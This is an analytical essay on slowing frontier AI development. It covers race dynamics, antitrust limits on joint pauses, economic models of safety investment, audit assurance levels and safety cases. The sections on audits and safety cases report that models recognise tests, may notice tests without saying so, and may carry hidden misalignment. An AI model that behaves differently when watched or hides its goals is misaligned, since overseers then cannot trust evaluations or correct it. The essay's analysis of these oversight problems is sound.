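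Both men could be right that an extra year would help a great deal. Cutting the chance of a takeover from 75 to 40 per cent would be a large improvement, but the result would still not be safe. If the chance at full speed were 5 per cent, a similar proportional cut would leave it below 3 per cent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous AI is to begin with and how quickly alignment research is succeeding, and neither side has evidence that would settle it. Amodei also expects a lot from studying current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

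In July, the AI Futures Project described the agreement it wants in *AI 2040*, a scenario built around what the group calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, which lets each country see what the others are doing. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they then advance slowly together. The group recommends the plan but does not expect it to happen.

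Supporters also disagree about when to start slowing development. IFP, a think tank in Washington, suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed those thresholds, the government would encourage them to shift resources to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. This would avoid a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary. Lifland and colleagues think waiting is dangerous because by the time everyone agreed that companies had crossed one threshold, the companies might have crossed a worse one. In August the group was confident that development should slow sharply once AI could fully automate software engineering, but its members disagreed about whether to slow it immediately.

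### If America slows and China does not

Sacks's warning that delays would help China applies even more to a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic itself made a version of this argument in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, writing that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid wasting an advantage that rests on computing power.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that America leads China by about four to eight months. They think China would still need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies rely on American work. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered, so they would have less to copy if American development slowed.

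On these estimates, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up perhaps a sixth of the available time, while a 15 per cent cap would use up roughly all of it. The objection is therefore much stronger against the cap than against Amodei's proposal. Lifland and colleagues accept that domestic rules can gain at most a year or so, but reply that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That would require good intelligence about Chinese progress. It could also be dangerous, because companies would suddenly be free to move large numbers of chips back into capability research when their models were already powerful.

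Their other reply is that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they rush to build superhuman AI, China may steal it soon afterwards. A company that improved its security while developing models more slowly might end up with a larger lead. This is a good argument for combining a speed limit with security requirements, but a computing cap alone would not make models harder to steal.

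China might also choose to slow down, since its leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. But its public reaction to the American calls has so far been hostile. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China called them a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping American restrictions on its access to advanced chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that this would preserve the American lead. Plan A offers China more because it would let other countries' companies catch up, but that would also make it harder to win support in Washington.

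### Why companies cannot simply agree

If every company would rather slow down together than race, they could in principle sign a contract to do so. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. In the United States, its lawyers might have to advise against signing such a contract because it could violate antitrust law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But courts condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are the classic example. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

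A safety defence might fail even if a court was willing to weigh the benefits. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic in a case about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. But a company that relied on that sympathy would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

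Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models until someone has investigated. The legal risk depends on how companies arrange this. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to trust that rivals will stop. A formal contract is much riskier legally, and having each company sign separately with a shared auditor falls somewhere in between. Felstead points out that the firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

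On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July employee statement, and argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Public support is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract would be, but the suit gives companies a reason to say less to one another.

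Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one before starting. Both may be right, because sharing a test method is legally much safer than agreeing on a speed limit. Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance.

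Officials have been suspicious of the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that request both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, and Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

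The suspicion is reasonable even if the executives are sincere. If the leading companies privately agreed to spend only 15 per cent of their computing power on capability research, they would save money on research, have more chips to sell to customers and worry less about a rival's next model. Their profits might rise whether or not anyone became safer, so companies forming a cartel would have good reason to call it a safety agreement.

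A law would avoid most of this difficulty. Felstead writes that if Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy, and the same reasoning should cover a computing cap or a waiting period. Public officials would set the limit, so the companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves. Even the subscribers suing the four companies say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

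## How strongly competition pulls effort away from safety

Zuckerberg thinks competition rewards careful companies, while supporters of a speed limit think it puts them at such a disadvantage that only a rule binding every developer will help. Outsiders can rarely see how a frontier developer weighs safety against speed, so much of this argument rests on mathematical models and games people play for money.

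### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of the problem, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, but each chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to rule out a disaster). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

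Suppose capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when each team makes its best choice given what the others do.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
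| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Adding teams raises the risk because a team benefits from its own safety work only if it wins. With ten evenly matched teams, each has a one in ten chance of winning. A team then loses little by cutting safety, but gains as much speed as it would with fewer rivals.

Information raises the risk because teams can then see when a race is close. The team in second place would drop all its safety work if that let it win, so the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows. With two teams, the average lead is a third, which limits the leader's average safety level to a third. Teams with no information choose a safety level of a half, since each can hope to be well ahead.

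These figures depend heavily on how much the teams dislike losing. If each team valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, two uninformed teams would take no risk, and two informed teams would run a 42 per cent risk. The teams also choose only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

### A race for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies would develop AI if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three identical companies each give 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research and decide how to split the rest between serving customers and capability research.

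The three companies are competing for a commercial prize, and each is more likely to win it by arriving early. A company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy all three businesses, but each company cares only about losing its own.

Slowing down costs money but gives safety research time to make later models less dangerous. Gan calculates how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard, which is close to probability when risks are small, before a company accepts it. Under a common rule for all companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because delay doesn't change who wins and costs the companies only a month's discounting of future profits. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again comes from discounting,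 0.5 from ignoring its rivals' losses, and 7.5 from the prize for winning.

In the main scenario, the racing companies each put half their computing power into capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

This rule nearly halts capability research, giving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power. It maximises the companies' combined value rather than society's, so it leaves out what people would lose by waiting four more years for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the industry. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best version would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

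### Why audits do not slow this race

Gan also considers requiring every company to spend more on safety without limiting its speed. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent.

Auditors who check safety work don't change what a company gains by arriving before its rivals. In the model, the extra safety even encourages companies to speed up, because a safer company has less to gain from another month of delay. Their capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent of computing power. If safety research becomes more productive, the companies also race faster and lose between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

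The model probably exaggerates this response. Companies that put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety and 75 per cent into capability research have none left to serve customers. The companies in the model accept this because they would earn nothing from customers during the race. A real company would give up revenue it needs to pay for its chips.

Gan applies the result to the safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, and concludes that it won't slow the race. The argument is weaker against the testing regimes that Amodei and ARI propose. If a regulator can hold back an AI system until it is safe enough, a company that rushes may not release its system any earlier. Even in the model behind the result, requiring more safety work lowers the risk by more than 21 percentage points, which would be a very large benefit if the real danger were that high.

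A single company that slows down achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three companies adopted the research share set by the rule, its rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The result supports Amodei's view that voluntary restraint isn't enough, although the rivals slow down somewhat in this scenario.

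Publishing all capability research, as companies do in Plan A, would slow them as much as the common rule if they published it immediately, because no company could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice companies would publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they published.

### Assumptions behind the 18 months

Gan inferred the strength of competition from assumptions rather than measuring it. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research. He then chose the value of a head start that would lead them to use that much. Companies might also do so because better models bring in more customers, in which case Gan would be wrong to attribute their choice to the race. Only the outcomes under other rules, such as the 69 months, are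 results of the model.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. In the rows for a lower risk and a longer takeoff, racing companies are again assumed to spend half their computing power on capability research.

| Change to the scenario | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| Risk at full speed is 25%, not 75% | 50% | 25% | 4% |
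| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | 50% | 75% | 4% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Two companies | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| Four companies | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Safety research is a quarter less productive | 95% | 89% | 7% |

Racing is more dangerous than the common rule in every row, but the companies' behaviour varies widely from row to row. Halving the importance of a head start cuts capability research from half of all computing power to a twelfth. Predicting what companies will do with this model therefore requires a good estimate of how much a head start matters, and nobody has one.

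The prize also matters less when the danger is smaller. In the main scenario, removing the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. In a milder scenario, with a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent. Removing the contest closes less of the gap if each company already counts its rivals' losses. Averaging the results of making these two changes in either order gives 65 per cent in the main scenario and 44 per cent in the milder one.

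If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the companies would put more than half their computing power into capability research even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. At those levels, impatience and indifference to others' losses would be enough to explain the assumed pace, so ending the rivalry might not slow the companies much.

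The model's results also depend on delay making AI safer. If safety research made no progress during the extra months, the racing companies would not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

### When customers can see the harm

Competition can also push companies to do more safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider whose customers are competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use the same language model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or penalties. Each agency can train its chatbot further to prevent such accidents, and the provider can improve the underlying model for all of them.

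The agencies do more of this training than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. The business it takes is worth a lot to that agency but doesn't add to the industry's total profit.

Suppose five agencies offer services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling safety training halves the accidents it is meant to prevent. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies do 53 per cent more safety training than would be best for industry profit, but about 3 per cent less than would be best for industry profit and customers' gains from the service combined. Even that higher standard leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

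In this model, adding competitors lowers the level of safety that agencies reach when they do their own safety training. Each additional agency reduces the others' sales, so they have less to gain from preventing accidents.

The provider's safety work helps every agency, but the provider has to bargain with each of them over fees and keeps only part of what they gain. It may therefore do less safety work than the agencies would together be willing to pay for. A required minimum would help, as long as it isn't so strict that the provider leaves the market.

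Frontier developers are in the provider's position, so the encouraging result applies mainly to their customers. The provider in the model has no competitors, so its underinvestment doesn't come from a race. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement of the rules. The model supports Zuckerberg's claim that the market punishes unreliable products, but it can't support the same claim about harm to strangers.

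### When rivals can respond

Companies in a real race can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a company's capabilities can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the leading company's capabilities do not exceed safety knowledge. Once they do, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

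Suppose that a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, that a rival's lowers them by 10 per cent, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Suppose too that the danger is the same however far ahead of safety the companies get. The model then gives three ranges:

- If the disaster rate is below 5 per cent a year, the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
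- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10 per cent, racing flat out whatever happens is no longer a stable outcome, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

Fear of disaster can therefore restrain companies that care only about profit. But the disaster rates needed to restrain them rise in proportion to how fast progress increases their profits. If both profit effects were ten times as large, the companies would need to face a disaster rate of 50 per cent a year before they could sustain a safe pace. This is worrying because AI companies' revenues have been growing very quickly.

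In the middle range, both companies usually prefer the safe pace but may still end up racing. One company can't fix this by slowing down alone if it expects its rival to keep going. Outside oversight could help without large penalties by giving each company good reason to believe the other will slow down.

Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to sustain. If a company secretly works at full speed for six months while its rival keeps to half speed, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. In the middle range, the safe pace lasts only if the delay before a rival reacts is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by revealing what a company has built before it releases anything.

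Knowing about rivals therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams use the information to decide how much safety to skip. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies use it to check that a rival is keeping to the safe pace, and they can respond if it isn't. Real companies can respond too, which favours disclosure. But if no company has agreed to slow down or expects to, publishing their capabilities could still make a close race worse.

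The companies in this model fear disaster only because it would put them out of business. The risk of a cyberattack that did enormous damage to others but left the developer in business would not restrain them. The model also fixes the rate at which safety knowledge grows, so it explains how fast companies develop AI but not how much they spend on safety.

### Disagreement without a race

A developer with no rivals may still take too much risk if it is more optimistic than everyone else. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a single developer that can try its system on a limited group of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The developer thinks the system is less dangerous than the regulator does.

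If the developer and the regulator agreed about the danger, charging the developer for whatever harm occurred would lead it to make the right choices. An optimistic developer expects the charge to be small, so it takes more risk than the regulator wants. This is a problem for liability even when a company can pay in full. In the opening example, a company that bore the whole loss but thought the danger was a quarter of its true size would spend $2.53 billion on safety instead of $3.91 billion, making disaster four times as likely.

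The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance. To get the size of the trial right, it would have to adjust the tax for what the developer really believes. But a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried, so it has no reason to be honest.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control works better. The regulator limits the size of a trial, looks at the results, and approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the method still works when the developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. This is a strong argument for testing systems and giving the regulator the power to block them.

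However, the model measures every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the same power keeps useful systems off the market. The model also assumes that a successful trial gives both sides the same information about the danger, and that the regulator acts in society's interest. Most of Tabarrok's objections to government are to these assumptions.

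### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in a race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. Their average age was 28, and 44 per cent were from South Africa.

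Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid slightly more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which the two shared if they were level.

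Only a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. The first was that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The second was that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their attitude to risk made no clear difference.

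The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the others. That group played unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for personal characteristics. The groups also differed in composition, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

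The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In the simpler analyses, the odds of a person playing unsafe were a little more than twice as high when their opponent had just done so. People whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

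The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step further behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of playing unsafe. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis included each person's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. After playing unsafe, by contrast, people were more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead. An analysis that ignored the previous round's combination of choices found no significant effect of position, and its estimate was also in the opposite direction.

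The game's rules made some unsafe play very attractive. In a nine-round race where both players always chose safe, each would earn the equivalent of £1.18. A player who switched to unsafe just once would win the whole prize, with an expected payoff of about £1.99 even in the group with the highest risk. Whether real AI companies face a similar incentive depends on how much of the market goes to a company that is slightly ahead.

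Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to other people. The study is very little evidence that companies become reckless when they fall behind, but it is some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, which would make visible restraint by a leading company more valuable.

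### From models to companies

Whether competition improves safety in a model depends on the incentives the model assumes. Competition improves safety in Tsoy's model because businesses pay for their own accidents, and worsens it in Gan's because arriving first brings a prize. A frontier developer has both an incentive to avoid accidents and an incentive to arrive first.

None of these models shows how large either pressure is at a particular company. They also treat each company as a single decision-maker with one aim, while a real developer has founders, investors and staff who disagree. The choices of people playing online for a £2 prize are weak evidence of how a board would decide whether to delay a product worth billions.

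Better evidence of a strong pull would be a company regularly shortening its safety tests or moving chips away from safety research in the weeks after a competitor's release. The logs of computing use that Larsen and Dean propose would show whether chips had been moved. Test times would be harder to interpret, because a company may finish sooner by using better tools or by skipping difficult cases. An outsider would have to examine the tests themselves to tell which had happened.

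## Whether outsiders can measure the safety they are meant to reward

Regulators and insurers can reward a developer only for what they can observe, such as a test score or a year without accidents. If the developer can improve what they observe without reducing the danger, it will put some of its effort into doing that. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure.

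Suppose that in the opening example the law requires a test score that the $400 billion company could reach with $3.91 billion of real safety work. The company can also coach its model for the test, which raises the score and leaves the danger unchanged. If a dollar of coaching adds as much to the score as *m* dollars of real work, then each dollar of real work saves the company 1/*m* dollars of coaching. The company does real work until the remaining chance of disaster is

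(1 − 1/*m*)·*k*/*L*

Without the rule, the chance would be *k*/*L*, or 0.25 per cent, so the rule cuts the danger by a fraction of 1/*m*. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Effect of a dollar of coaching on the score | Real safety work | Coaching | Chance of disaster implied by the score | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as real work | 3.91 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Twice real work | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.02% | 0.125% |
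| Ten times real work | 1.49 | 0.24 | 0.02% | 0.225% |

Raising the pass mark would not help in the last two rows, because the company would meet the higher mark entirely with coaching. Making coaching less effective would help a lot, so government testers have good reason to use methods the company has never seen. Even the test in the last row is slightly better than no test, unless people trust the score and therefore use the model more freely.

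### Behaviour, practices and total risk

An overseer may want to know how a model behaves, how a company works, or how much danger the company creates overall. The most developed checks are tests of the model's behaviour. Getting a model to do something dangerous once is enough to prove that it can, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded.

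A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from the developers' own reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the runs examined, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 33.8 per cent of samples. The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show which company's model notices more often.

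Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. In testing of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, spontaneous mentions fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent, while the share of tests the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent. An overseer who rewarded developers for models that rarely mention tests might get models that notice tests without saying so.

Company practices are easier to check if auditors have enough access. They can read the records of a release decision, interview the people who made it and rerun some of the tests. In 2026, outside testers with deep access found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring. But auditors can check the wrong practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that it is easy to examine "what is most legible rather than what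 is most risk-relevant".

A company could pass a safety audit and still have dangerous systems. The audit might approve its flagship product but miss a riskier model that only the company's researchers use. The company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Components that are each safe might be dangerous together. Or the public product might be well defended while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take them and run the model without its safeguards.

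Total risk is the hardest to check and the closest to what society cares about. Regulators, like insurers, would learn little from years without a disaster, because they would need about 15,000 of them to be 95 per cent confident that a company had cut its annual chance of disaster to the 0.02 per cent in society's best plan. Overseers therefore have to infer total risk from tests, practices and arguments about how these fit together. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to do this for frontier AI, and say that some emerging safety practices may undermine established methods of risk management.

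### Four levels of audit

Brundage works at the auditing institute AVERI, and his many co-authors include staff from METR and other groups that assess AI. Their proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, so readers know how much the auditor could rule out.

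| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it should catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
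| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of results, practices that depart from policy | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself |
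| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, physical inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by midyear. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

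The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters most for incentives. At level 2, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Their audits may therefore greatly help a careless company that is willing to improve. But a company that deliberately underinvests in safety and hides it has much less to fear from them, and this is the kind of company that outside penalties are supposed to deter.

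A lack of qualified people is a bigger obstacle to better audits than a lack of money. In the opening example, raising the company's safety spending from $1.39 billion to $3.91 billion leaves society $9 billion better off, so a $5 million audit is worth its cost if it has at least a 1 in 1,800 chance of causing that increase. But many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want to replace arrangements in which companies choose and pay their auditors.

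An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. A company that retrains its models constantly could display a certificate for a system it no longer runs. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse when a company makes a material change to its systems, but the field has not agreed on which changes are material.

Access has improved since January. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

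Deeper access will often have this effect, because the most revealing information tends to be the most secret. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary. That could work well if a regulator acts on the full report. If no regulator receives it, the public has to trust the auditor much as it had to trust the company before.

### How a safety case works

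A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as energy and transport adopted the method after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, when critics argued that following design rules had not made companies think hard enough about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how to adapt the method to frontier AI.

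The developer begins a safety case by stating which model it covers, who will use the model and with what safeguards. It then sets an objective. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. The developer breaks this objective into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as test results, expert opinion or a report from outside testers. The illustration also allows for about a year of improvement from better prompting and tools. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

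An independent reviewer checks the developer's safety argument for missing dangers, weak evidence and steps that don't follow. The company's board or a regulator then decides. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer must explain why passing its tests makes the system safe, not just list the tests. Under a fixed list of requirements, it would not have to explain this.

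For a weak model, the developer can simply show that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it tries. Once a model has that ability, the developer must instead show that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this kind about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Two of its eight main claims are that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about, and that if one does, the company is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its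 models may notice tests more often than it believes.

Small differences in such judgements can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 1 per cent and the chance of preventing a catastrophe at 70 per cent, while another puts them at 5 and 55 per cent. Both could accept Anthropic's wording, but the first would put the remaining risk at 0.3 per cent and the second at 2.25 per cent, more than seven times as high.

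METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

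The other review had much deeper access, which made a difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

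### Could a dangerous model ever pass?

Many supporters of slower development would require a company to convince outside auditors with a safety case before deploying a model, and to halt development if it failed. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that this would fail today. In Westover's view, nobody knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement, without an agreed method, while companies and governments pressed them to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

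Such reviews would also give companies bad incentives. If reviewers can't tell a careful company's case from a careless one's, the threat of rejection encourages both companies to write more persuasive reports, but not to do more safety work. Westover adds that companies might keep new models in-house and avoid tests in which their models could misbehave. Outsiders would then know less about what the models can do.

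Westover would not rely on deployment decisions even if auditors could judge them perfectly. A company that never deploys a dangerous model may still discover how to build one, and a thief could steal the method. Waiting for clear danger also leaves little time to negotiate with other countries. He prefers blunt limits that can start immediately, such as a six-month delay before a new model may help with AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

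In his November essay, published the same day as Westover's, Amodei makes the opposite case. He argues that the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a rule that ignores these choices gives companies no reason to make them well. Deutscher reports that Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman likewise want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold.

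Comparing safeguards with capabilities is easier than calculating total risk. An overseer who doesn't know the exact chance of disaster can still see that a model has become much better at cyberattacks while the company's security has stayed the same. But the comparison doesn't show how much safeguards would need to improve, and a company could present many small improvements as matching one large increase in danger.

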